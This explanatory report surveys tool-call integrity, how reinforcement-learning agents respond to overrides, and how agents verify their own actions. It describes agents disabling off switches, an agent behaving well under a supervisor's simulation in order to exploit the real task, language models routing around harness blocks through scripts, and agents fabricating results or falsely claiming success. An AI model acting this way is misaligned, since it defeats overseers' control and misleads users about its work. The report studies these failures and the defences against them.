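A valid signature from sign-c proves that the holder of the provider's key sent this call in answer to this request, and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the call was wise, because the provider will also sign the call if the payment agent writes £500 instead of £50, or is misled by a malicious web page into paying a thief.

A signature also does not show that the call took effect. PowerShell can still remove quotation marks after the checking program has approved a command, and the bank may reject a valid payment. Only checking the result can catch these failures. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) shows that two components can read the same message differently, so the check must also apply to the exact call that runs.

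Guan also notes that a signature doesn't prove which model produced the response, or that the provider added no hidden instructions. If the signer is dishonest, the signature proves only that the signer sent the message.

### Who has to cooperate

When Liu and colleagues published their survey, no provider cryptographically protected tool calls all the way from the model to the user. Luo and colleagues had to run the signing program themselves, on a relay they controlled. They argue that adoption could start with one provider, since it and its users would benefit without waiting for others. The provider would need a key and have to sign each response.

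An honest relay operator could use an attestation to distinguish itself from its competitors, but one that secretly substitutes a cheaper model would risk exposure if providers signed their responses. Wu and colleagues found that seven of ten low-price relays gave measurably different answers from the provider's own service for at least one model, though substitution is only one possible explanation. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that detection alone cannot solve the problem and proposes introducing protections in stages that each offer an immediate benefit.

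Until providers or relays adopt such protections, users who need to be sure that calls arrive unaltered can connect directly to the provider, though they lose the relay's convenience or lower price. Users who keep a relay can limit the damage by having their own software enforce tool permissions and inspect each command before running it, as Wu and colleagues recommend. These checks would have stopped the forbidden calls the researchers observed, but they won't catch an altered call that looks like ordinary work.

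## What learning agents do when their actions are overridden

Blocking or editing a learning agent's actions changes the experience it learns from. The agent may come to rely on the overrides, work around them, or carry on as if nobody had intervened, depending largely on how its learning algorithm handles the difference between the issued and the executed action.

### Decision processes with modified actions

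In reinforcement learning, an agent in a state s takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state s′. If the probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action, this is a Markov decision process. The agent looks for a policy π that maximizes its total reward, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Many algorithms estimate the value Q(s, a) of each action and pick the action with the highest estimate.

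Langlois and Everitt extend a Markov decision process with a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed when the agent has policy π and is in state s. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. Rewards and new states depend on the executed action.

Suppose a robot's policy at a junction is to go forward with probability 80 percent, left with 15 percent and right with 5 percent, and a safety rule forbids going forward. One simple way to apply the rule is to rescale the remaining probabilities. The robot then goes left 75 percent of the time and right 25 percent, although its policy still assigns 80 percent probability to going forward.

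The function depends on the whole policy, so it can also describe a supervisor who looks at more than the current action. Before letting the agent act, the supervisor might simulate it in another situation or examine the inside of its neural network.

### Four training objectives

In an ordinary decision process, the common reinforcement learning objectives all lead to the same best policies. Langlois and Everitt show that these objectives can lead to different policies when something modifies the agent's actions.

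**Reward maximisation** looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

π = argmax E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Evolution strategies try out many variants of a policy and move towards those that get more total reward. Overrides affect that total, so the best policy takes them into account.

**Bellman optimality** defines the value of an action by assuming that the agent will take the best action at the next step:

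Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

P_A doesn't appear in this equation, so the solution is the same as if every command were executed as issued. Q-learning uses this objective.

**Policy value with the chosen next action** replaces the best next action with one drawn from the agent's own policy:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from π(s′)

The agent's policy must also pick the action with the highest Q. Again P_A is absent, and the solution ignores overrides.

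**Policy value with the executed next action** uses the same equation, but draws a′ from P_A(· | π, s′), the distribution of executed actions. The estimates therefore include the effects of later overrides, but the agent still picks its current action as if that action were sure to be executed.

The last two objectives come from two adaptations of the Sarsa algorithm, which Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa.

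An agent that takes overrides into account can avoid them in two ways. It can steer towards states where they are weaker, for instance by disabling an off switch or hiding from its supervisor. It can also adopt a policy that doesn't trigger them, which may mean behaving well or merely looking harmless when inspected.

| Objective | Algorithm | Reason to seek states with weaker overrides | Reason to shape the policy so as not to trigger them |
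|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Policy value, chosen next action | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Policy value, executed next action | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

The last objective may have no solution. Langlois and Everitt give an example with one state and three actions. Actions 1 and 2 end the episode, with rewards of 2 and −2, while action 3 earns 1 and returns the agent to the same state. A supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the agent's policy is certain to pick action 3.

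Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the policy always picks action 3. Taking it once gives a reward of 1, but the supervisor then replaces the next action, which gives a reward of −2, so action 3 is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. The agent should switch to action 1, which is worth 2. But once the policy is no longer certain to pick action 3, the supervisor stops intervening, and action 3 is worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The agent should then always pick action 3, which brings the supervisor back, so no policy is consistent with its own value estimates.

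Langlois and Everitt derive the two kinds of incentive from causal diagrams. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues later questioned this method in *Discovering Agents* (2022), pointing out that one diagram can have several interpretations that lead to different conclusions about incentives. They trust the method only if the rules governing everything other than the agent's decisions don't respond to anything else in the model. A supervisor who changes the rules for intervening as the agent learns seems to break this condition. The equations don't depend on the diagrams, but they also assume that P_A stays fixed.

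### A short route and a safe route

Suppose an agent is five steps from a goal worth 1, and a supervisor has a 50 percent chance of stopping it for good on the way. A seven-step route to the same goal first passes a button that switches off the supervisor's control. The discount factor is 0.9.

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring overrides | 0.9⁵ = 0.59 | 0.9⁷ = 0.48 |
| Counting overrides | 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.30 | 0.48 |

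A learner that ignores overrides takes the short route without pressing the button, while a reward maximiser takes the long route and presses it. Empirical Sarsa also takes the long route and presses the button if the supervisor intervenes after the first step, because its estimates include later overrides.

The reward maximiser acts to increase its expected reward, not out of hostility to the supervisor. The two extra steps reduce the goal's value by 19 percent, so it would leave the button alone if the chance of being stopped were below 19 percent.

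Q-learning can ignore a supervisor's interruptions even when they happen half the time. When the supervisor stops the agent, the algorithm records the executed action, "stay", and lowers its estimate of the value of staying. Its estimate for "forward" changes only when the agent does move forward. The algorithm correctly learns that moving forward leads to the goal and staying doesn't, but it never learns how often an attempt to move forward ends in staying.

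A Q-learning agent still needs experience of what each action does. Langlois and Everitt's proof that Q-learning ignores modifications assumes that the agent executes every action repeatedly in every state. If the supervisor always stopped the agent at the same point, the agent would have no experience of what lay beyond it.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies the special case in which a person temporarily takes control of a learning agent. Its example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. A trip outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

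Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, so that it isn't part of the task:

executed policy = θI(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θI(s)) π(a | s)

I(s) is the tendency to interrupt in state s, and π_INT is the policy that the interruption imposes, such as standing still. The number θ, which rises towards 1 over time, keeps interruptions from being certain so that the agent can still explore. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it learns to act as well as possible assuming it will never be interrupted again.

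*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that making an agent interruptible is easy, since the interruption formula works for any policy. It is harder to keep interruptions from changing what the agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. They fixed Sarsa by drawing the next action in its update from the agent's own policy, as Virtual Sarsa also does. They also constructed a safely interruptible version of an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down.

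*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments for learning agents, includes one with an off switch, which Sarsa learned to disable and Q-learning did not. The paper attributes the difference to Sarsa being on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, while Q-learning is off-policy and can learn about a different policy.

Langlois and Everitt show that this explanation is wrong, or at least incomplete. They classify both Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa as on-policy, yet only Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides. Virtual Sarsa is arguably off-policy, because the actions it learns from don't follow its own policy, but the explanation also fails for Q-learning. By their analysis, Q-learning would take overrides into account if it recorded the issued action instead of the executed one, and it would still be off-policy.

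### A supervisor that simulates the agent

Langlois and Everitt tested their predictions in an environment where an agent chooses between performing a task in simulation and in reality. In both, it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent reaches the real task, a supervisor first simulates what the agent would do in the simulated task. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

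In 10 percent of cases, the environment sends the agent to the opposite place from the one it chose. The average rewards below result from the learned policies and include those cases.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
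| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality and completed the task everywhere would earn 1.8. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa started out behaving this way because of the order in which they broke ties, then learned policies that earned less. Each algorithm ended with the same policy in all 100 of its training runs.

Evolution strategies found the highest-reward policy: behave well in the simulation so that the supervisor lets the agent exploit the real task. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor when they try to exploit it. Evolution strategies needed orders of magnitude more training data. An algorithm with an incentive to deceive its supervisor therefore won't necessarily find a way to do so quickly.

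### Ignoring overrides and ignoring damage

The algorithms that left the off switch alone had a corresponding weakness in another environment adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where a bottle of whisky stands between the agent and its goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but in Langlois and Everitt's version, random actions replace 90 percent of the agent's later actions and tend to lead it away from the goal.

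| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

None of the algorithms handled both the off switch and the whisky correctly, because both make the executed action differ from the issued one, and an algorithm either takes such differences into account or doesn't. A robot trained in this way to ignore its supervisor's overrides would also have no incentive to avoid a movement that damages its own motors.

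A designer who can tell a supervisor's override from damage can log them differently. For an override, the log should store the executed action, so that Q-learning ignores the override. For damage, it should store the issued action. Q-learning then treats the damage as part of the environment, in which trying to move right often moves the agent left, and learns to avoid the damage.

This solution has limits. Langlois and Everitt note that a modification can count as part of the world only if it depends on what the policy does in the current state. The supervisor who simulates the agent elsewhere doesn't meet this condition. The designer also has to know the cause of each modification, which can be hard when an override and a fault have the same effect.

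Ignoring overrides isn't always desirable. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent whose operators shut it down for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. The agent should not resist, but it should finish or pause its work beforehand, which it would not do if it assumed it would never be interrupted again. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

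### Training with a safety filter

Engineers face the same choice when they train a robot with a safety filter, a program that changes dangerous actions before the robot carries them out. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three designs. Action replacement substitutes a safe action, which need not resemble the original. Action projection substitutes the closest safe action. Action masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions, so no action needs to be overridden.

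Published advice seems contradictory about whether an agent should learn from the action it issued or the one that was executed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic, the part of a learning system that estimates values, on the executed action, because otherwise the critic will credit outcomes to actions that never took place. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same recommendation. Yet other methods train successfully on the issued action.

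What a critic learns depends on whether it is trained on the executed action or the issued one. Suppose a drone issues a command for 40 units of thrust, a filter reduces it to 10, and the drone climbs gently. A critic trained on the executed action learns that 10 units of thrust produce a gentle climb, while a critic trained on the issued action learns that commanding 40 produces a gentle climb. The second relationship holds as long as the filter is present, so it would be a mistake to use that critic to predict what the drone would do without the filter.

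Recording the executed action doesn't fully determine what a critic learns, because its estimate also depends on the next action. If the update also filters the next action, as in the Koopman paper, the critic learns the value of the filtered behaviour. If the update uses the agent's unfiltered next action, the agent learns as if the filter would not intervene again, which resembles Virtual Sarsa.

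On-policy methods that adjust a policy directly need the probability that the policy gave to the action it chose. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) therefore says that on-policy algorithms must store the action the policy issued, even if the filter replaced it. Off-policy algorithms can store either the issued or the executed action, and storing the executed action amounts to treating the filter as an expert to learn from.

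*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest theoretical case for learning from the issued action. It treats the filter φ as part of the environment, so for the agent, issuing action a in state s has the effect of φ(s, a). A perfect filter always returns a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. The paper proves that an agent that learns the best policy for this filtered environment gets as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the safety rules, provided the same filter stays in place after training.

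They tested this on a simulated car in two tasks. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop safely, and intervened if the attempt failed. With this filter, the car never broke a safety rule in five training runs of each task, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of cars trained without a filter. A second filter, which relied on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter. The proof doesn't cover filters that make such errors or filters that block safe actions the task requires.

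Even a perfect filter can make learning harder. If the drone's limit is 10 units of thrust, commands for 12 and 40 have the same result. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). A critic trained on issued actions gives 12 and 40 the same value, so an agent that commands 40 gets no signal to command less, even if the best thrust is 8.

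The alternative they study makes the filter part of the policy and calculates how a small change in the issued action would change the executed one. This has the same difficulty, because changing the issued action from 40 to 39 still produces an executed action of 10. They prove that both designs have the same best achievable value, and that for some algorithms with randomised policies the training updates are also identical. For deterministic policies the updates differ, and in their experiments aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy.

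A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the filter intervenes, often in proportion to the squared distance between the issued and executed actions. With a limit of 10 and a weight of 0.01, issuing 12 incurs a penalty of 0.04 and issuing 40 incurs a penalty of 9, so the agent has a reason to move towards the limit. Krasowski and colleagues found that a penalty improved training on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone. Markgraf and colleagues developed a similar remedy for filters inside the policy, and found that with suitable remedies this design could match or outperform placing the filter outside the policy.

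Penalizing overrides deliberately gives the agent an incentive to avoid them. This is useful if the agent can avoid an override only by issuing a safe action, but riskier if it can fool or evade the filter or human supervisor. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to defeat a learned filter with adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a neural network to make mistakes.

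*FAITH* (2026), a method tested on simulated humanoid robots, trains the task policy without adding a safety penalty to the task. The policy learns from the actions it issues and the rewards that follow after filtering, so it adapts to the filter. *FAITH* trains the filter separately, with its own safety critic. Like Oh and colleagues' method, it suits a robot that will always have its filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* warns that an agent can come to depend on a filter and perform badly without it.

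If the overrides will stop after training, as when a safety driver leaves the car, the agent should not learn to rely on them. It helps to store the executed actions and use an objective that ignores overrides. But if the driver always kept the car on the road, the car has no experience of leaving it, so its designers would need to test the car before removing the driver.

### Language models in harnesses

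Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of outputs that led to high rewards. The earlier results are least informative about these methods. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classifies them as not safely interruptible, though this can sometimes be fixed. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether methods that search directly for a policy could easily be made safely interruptible.

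In the simplest arrangement, a model writes a tool call, the harness blocks or edits it, and the training program rewards the model's original text based on the final result. The model is therefore trained on the action it issued, and the harness is treated as part of the environment. By the analysis above, training should favour whatever works with the overrides in place. If a harness blocks a command that deletes files, and some runs succeed because the model put the same deletion inside a script, training will make such scripts more likely. Penalising blocked calls would strengthen this effect unless the harness also caught the scripts.

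The result could be different if the harness edits calls and the training record keeps only the edited version. Suppose the payment agent writes £500, a person corrects it to £50, and the payment earns a reward. Training on the original call makes £500 more likely, because the reward for the corrected payment is credited to it. Training on the corrected call makes £50 more likely, which may be what the designers want, but the usual policy-gradient formula assumes that the model produced the text it is learning from, and in this case a person changed that text.

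This assumption fails badly in one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments. An agent picks among three actions that earn 1, 0 and −1, and the environment tends to execute the actions that the agent's policy makes least likely. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst action and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning always chose the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, split its choices between the first two actions and earned −0.54, the lowest of all. Langlois and Everitt left explaining precisely why it behaves this way to future work. The experiment shows a risk in the method, but it doesn't predict how language models will behave, because few harnesses invert a model's preferences like this.

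Language models can also respond to overrides without further training. Kenton and colleagues observe that most agents trained by reinforcement learning would change their policy only if retrained, because their policy is frozen. A language model's weights may be frozen too, but the model reads the result of each call and can try something else in the same run. In the coding sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, agents recovered from about half of the loud failures by trying again. The same persistence could lead a model to try to get around a deliberate block, whichever objective its developers used in training.

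The theory therefore gives a reason to expect language models to adapt to overrides, but not a way to predict how often they would evade them. Its proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover problems small enough to list every state in a table, and a language model's earlier training on human text also shapes what it tries. A direct test would be to train copies of one model in a harness that sometimes blocks a useful tool but lets the model change the setting that controls the block. Some copies would learn from the calls they issued and others from the calls that were executed. Comparing how often each group changed the setting, with the block present and then removed, would show whether the choice between issued and executed calls matters as much for language models as it does in the gridworlds.

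## Should an agent check the effects of its own actions?

The case for checking an action's effect, even when the agent gets no error, rests on three premises:

1. Only the agent's end of the path has a record of what the action was meant to achieve.
2. A message that a command arrived doesn't show that the command had its effect.
3. Errors that nobody notices make later steps go wrong too.

If all three hold, no component along the path can fully replace the agent's own checks, and skipping them does more harm as tasks get longer.

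### The end-to-end argument

The first two premises come from *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984), a paper about computer networks. Its main example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The disk may return wrong data, software may garble the file in memory, the network may lose a packet, or either computer may crash halfway. A network with perfect delivery would prevent only the network's own errors.

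The program therefore needs a check that covers the whole transfer, from the original file to the copy on disk. It stores a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents, with the original. After the transfer, the receiving computer reads the copy back from its own disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it to the sender. If the two checksums differ, the program starts again. With this check, the network's reliability affects how often the program has to retry, but not whether the final copy is correct.

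A network at MIT had checksums only on each hop between gateways, the computers that joined its parts, and programmers assumed that this would keep their data intact. But the checksums didn't cover data inside a gateway's memory, and one gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. These errors damaged some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

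The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, provides an equally old example of the second premise. It notified the sender whenever it delivered a message, but applications got little use from this because a computer can receive a request and crash before acting on it. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that a useful acknowledgement has to come from the program that does the work and indicate whether the work was done. For the payment agent, a notice that the bank's server received the request is of little use, but an entry in the caterer's account shows that the payment went through.

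Arithmetic supports the third premise. If each step of a task has a 1 percent chance of failing silently, the chance that 100 steps all go right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. An agent that checked only at the end, and started over after each failure, would need 273 steps on average. If it checked after every ten steps and repeated only the faulty ten, it would need about 111 steps and 11 checks. Early checks save work only if the agent can safely repeat its steps.

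The argument shows where a complete check has to be, but it doesn't show that every action needs one. Under this argument, the harness can do the checking instead of the language model, provided that someone has given it the action's intended result.

### Lost replies and double payments

Suppose the payment agent sends 10,000 payments of £50 over a connection that loses 1 percent of requests and 1 percent of replies. About 100 requests never reach the bank. The bank carries out the other 9,900, but about 99 of its replies get lost. The agent gets no reply for about 199 payments, of which about 100 didn't happen and about 99 did.

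If it resends all 199, it pays about 99 people twice and loses £4,950. If it resends none, 100 people go unpaid. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, describes the problem with an equation:

O(s_commit) = O(s_no-commit)

Here O is what the agent observes, and the payment went through in one state but not in the other. The observation is the same in both states but the right next step differs, so even a more intelligent agent cannot reliably choose correctly. The agent needs more information, or a next step that is safe in both states.

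The agent can make a payment request safe to repeat by creating a unique key for each payment it intends and attaching that key to every attempt at the payment. The bank records the keys of the payments it has carried out. If it receives one of those keys again, it repeats its earlier reply and moves no money. The agent can now resend all 199 requests without paying anyone twice. About four of these will also go unanswered, and it can send those again. Engineers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

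The network cannot remove these duplicates, because a request that the agent deliberately resends looks like a new message. The receiving program has to recognise the duplicates. In SWALLOW, a storage system that Saltzer and colleagues describe, each write names an object and a version number, which together serve as a key.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes an action's key from the agent's identity, the action's type and content, and the time period in which the action falls. If the model issues the same payment again in a later period, the key changes and the bank pays twice. If the manager wants to send the caterer two payments of £50 in one period, the bank drops one of them. A random key that the harness stores with each intended payment would avoid both problems, as long as the harness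 can tell a repeat from a new payment.

A key also doesn't verify that the payment was correct. If a relay changed the account number, resending the request will only produce another confirmation of the wrong payment.

### A check with three answers

To find out what happened, the agent needs a postcondition, a statement about the world that should be true if the action had its intended effect. For the invoice, it might be "the caterer's account has received exactly one payment of £50 with this invoice number". A looser statement, such as "the caterer has received a payment", would also be true if the agent had paid £500, or if the only payment received was for last month's bill.

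A postcondition check returns true, false or unknown. Unknown is necessary because many systems show changes late. A bank may keep several copies of its records and answer an enquiry from a copy that doesn't yet include a payment the agent has just made. If the check could return only true or false, it would return false, and an agent without a unique key would pay again. When the check returns unknown, the agent should wait and repeat the enquiry, which is safe because an enquiry changes nothing. The check should return false only after the payment has had enough time to appear, so whoever writes the check has to know how long the bank's records can lag.

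Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues put such a check into a wrapper around each tool:

1. Send the call with its key.
2. If the tool reports a clear success or a clear failure, accept the report.
3. If the response is ambiguous, such as a timeout, wait and check the postcondition.
4. If the answer is true, report success. If it is unknown, wait and check again. If it is false, resend the call with the same key.
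5. After a set number of attempts, report failure.

They compared the wrapper with an agent that retried blindly. The 300 runs used simulated tools and one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, 35 percent of calls timed out after the tool had received them, and other calls took effect late or only in part.

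| Task and fault level | Success: blind retries | Success: wrapper | Duplicates: blind retries | Duplicates: wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

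The comparison probably overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the other agent was told to retry without checking and to leave out keys. The check also depends heavily on the postcondition. In the customer task, the agent was supposed to send exactly one welcome message, but the postcondition that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues give covers only the account's status and activation date. A run could satisfy it and still send two messages.

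In a separate test on the customer task, retrying without checking succeeded about 58 percent of the time. Checking and then retrying raised this to 72 percent, and checking without retrying raised it to 80 percent. The benefit therefore seems to come from the check, since each retry is another chance for something to go wrong.

At step 2, the wrapper accepts a clear report of success, so it would miss a commit message that lost its quotation marks or a payment that a relay redirected. Catching these errors requires a check after apparent successes too.

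### What the two generals problem rules out

A well-known result seems to show that checking can never establish for certain whether an action had its intended effect. Jim Gray formalized the underlying problem in 1978, and *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) describes it as the first distributed computing problem proved unsolvable.

Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy and will attack only together. They communicate by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. General B receives it, but A doesn't know that and won't risk attacking alone, so B sends a confirmation. Now B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

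No finite number of messages can guarantee that both generals attack together if any message might be lost. Suppose some plan works, and take the one that needs the fewest messages. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, and so attacks either way. The other general must then attack even if the message is lost. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the plan used as few as possible. That leaves only a plan with no messages, and the generals would not attack without communicating.

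Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses (1990) trace the difficulty to common knowledge in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*. The generals can attack only if both know that they are attacking, both know that both know this, and so on without end. *Common knowledge revisited* states that if delivery isn't guaranteed, neither general ever attacks under any correct protocol.

Unlike the generals, the payment agent only has to learn one fact about the bank, and a single reply is enough. The bank doesn't need to know that the reply arrived, because unique keys make repeated requests harmless. If 1 percent of enquiries and 1 percent of replies get lost, one exchange fails about 2 percent of the time, and three independent exchanges all fail about eight times in a million.

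The agent still has no guarantee of an answer by a fixed deadline. The impossibility also matters when two parties must act together or not at all. For example, no exchange of messages over a lossy connection can guarantee that the agent releases a payment at the same moment as a supplier releases the goods.

### When the check uses the same faulty path

A check adds little if it fails in the same cases as the action. The relay that changed the caterer's account number can also edit the bank's reply to show the right one, much as Stuxnet replayed normal sensor readings during its attacks. Suppose 1 percent of payments go wrong, and checking with the bank over a separate connection catches 90 percent of these, so that one payment in 1,000 goes wrong unnoticed. If the check passes through the same relay as the payment, it may catch none, and the manager will still trust the payments more than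 before.

To detect accidental changes, checking with a different operation on the same path is often independent enough. In the Git case, reading back the stored message works because PowerShell doesn't alter Git's output. To detect tampering, the agent needs evidence that the attacker cannot edit, such as a bank statement fetched over a direct connection or a reply with the bank's digital signature.

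Faulty data can defeat a check without any attacker. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web services. They injected nine types of fault into the tool calls, for a total of 2,100 runs. One type of fault returned only part of the data without reporting an error. In one such run, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000, the sum of the rows it had received, while the true total was $48,750.

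A monitor that combined a stronger language model with ordinary code watched the agents and could send an answer back for revision. The code checked whether the values in an answer appeared in the tools' output or followed from it, so an incorrect total computed from half the rows would pass. Across all faults, the monitor cut fabrication (wrong or unsupported answers stated as fact) from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. When the tool returned partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. In most of those runs the monitor never acted, because it started supervising only after an error had appeared. A separate query for the number of rows might have revealed that data was missing.

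An agent's own transcript is also weak evidence that it completed a task. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, of which 1,730 ended in failure. The agent falsely claimed to have completed the task in 45 percent of the failures on airline tasks and 47 percent on retail tasks, but only 3 percent on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also inspect the state of the system. Independent checks may discourage false claims, but only one domain allowed them, so other differences might explain the lower rate.

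Advani also had five language models judge the conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at distinguishing false successes from real ones. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, so the transcripts contained clues that the judges missed.

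### Whether the tool signals the failure

Agents are much better at reporting a failure when the tool's output flags it than when they have to notice it themselves. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, for values it could get only from a tool, which always returned something unusable. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value the tool's output didn't support or gave a false reason for withholding one.

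With a typical set of instructions, 14.1 percent of responses were dishonest. No responses were dishonest when the tool returned an error, but 45.3 percent were when it returned the status "ok" with the value blacked out. Requiring the model to write whether the retrieval had succeeded before giving its answer reduced the overall rate to 0.87 percent. Because every tool call in this benchmark fails, it cannot measure how often the requirement would make a model reject a good result.

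Kaynar and colleagues found a similar but less clear-cut pattern.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest report of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data, no error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Access to a file denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Here, agents sometimes fabricated answers even after a plain refusal. Their tasks had several steps, so they may have had other data to build an answer from. Fault type explained 1.6 times as much of the variation in fabrication as model choice did, though both explained only a small part.

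Telling the agents to be honest reduced fabrication from 17.3 to 13.7 percent overall, but didn't help with partial data. Kaynar and colleagues point out that an instruction not to invent data doesn't help an agent that hasn't noticed some is missing.

A tool can also misreport the agent's own action. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped an agent just after it had written to a database. They set the tool's message to success or failure, and independently kept or removed the change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from there, in 1,040 runs. The table gives the share of tasks the models completed.

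| | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change is missing | 28% | 45% |
| Change is present | 49% | 38% |

A false message lowered success in both cases. The agents still took some account of the database. After a false report of success, they repeated the request in 53 percent of runs, compared with 10 percent when the change had been made. A false report of failure often led to duplicates. Among tasks where the original action had added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51 percent of runs, compared with 4 percent after a true report of success. The failure message also stated that no data had changed, which may have discouraged the agents from checking.

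### Measuring before claiming success

Agents often don't check the effects of their actions unprompted, but a harness can require them to. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested this in computer-aided design, where an agent writes code that produces a mechanical part and software can measure the part exactly. Four models attempted 13 tasks three times each, giving 156 attempts per condition. An attempt counted as a silent failure if the agent declared the part finished and the part was valid but broke at least one requirement.

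| Condition | Silent failures | Claims of success that were true | Correct parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no measurements | 22 | 64% | 64% |
| Measurements, but the agent may claim success before seeing them | 14 | 68% | 64% |
| The agent must see measurements of the final part first | 5 | 96% | 78% |
| A separate checker sees the measurements and decides | 4 | 96% | 62% |

Having measurements available made the agents' claims only slightly more reliable. The rule that an agent must see the measurements of its final version before claiming success helped more. The drop from 14 silent failures to 5 could be chance, but the rise in true claims from 68 to 96 percent is too large for that. For two of the models, the runs with and without the rule were about three months apart, so changes in the models or their providers may have contributed to the difference.

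The separate checker was as reliable but less useful. It held back 11 correct parts, and the agents working with it more often failed to produce a valid part. Measuring also doesn't guarantee that an agent acts on the result. One agent noted in its final reply that a hole was half the required length, but still declared the part finished.

Most of these failures were probably bad decisions that the software carried out correctly. Checking the effect catches both these and divergences, because it compares the result with the requirement, whatever the cause. Rodrigues and colleagues report that enforced measurement raised average token use from about 950 for a single attempt to 4,400.

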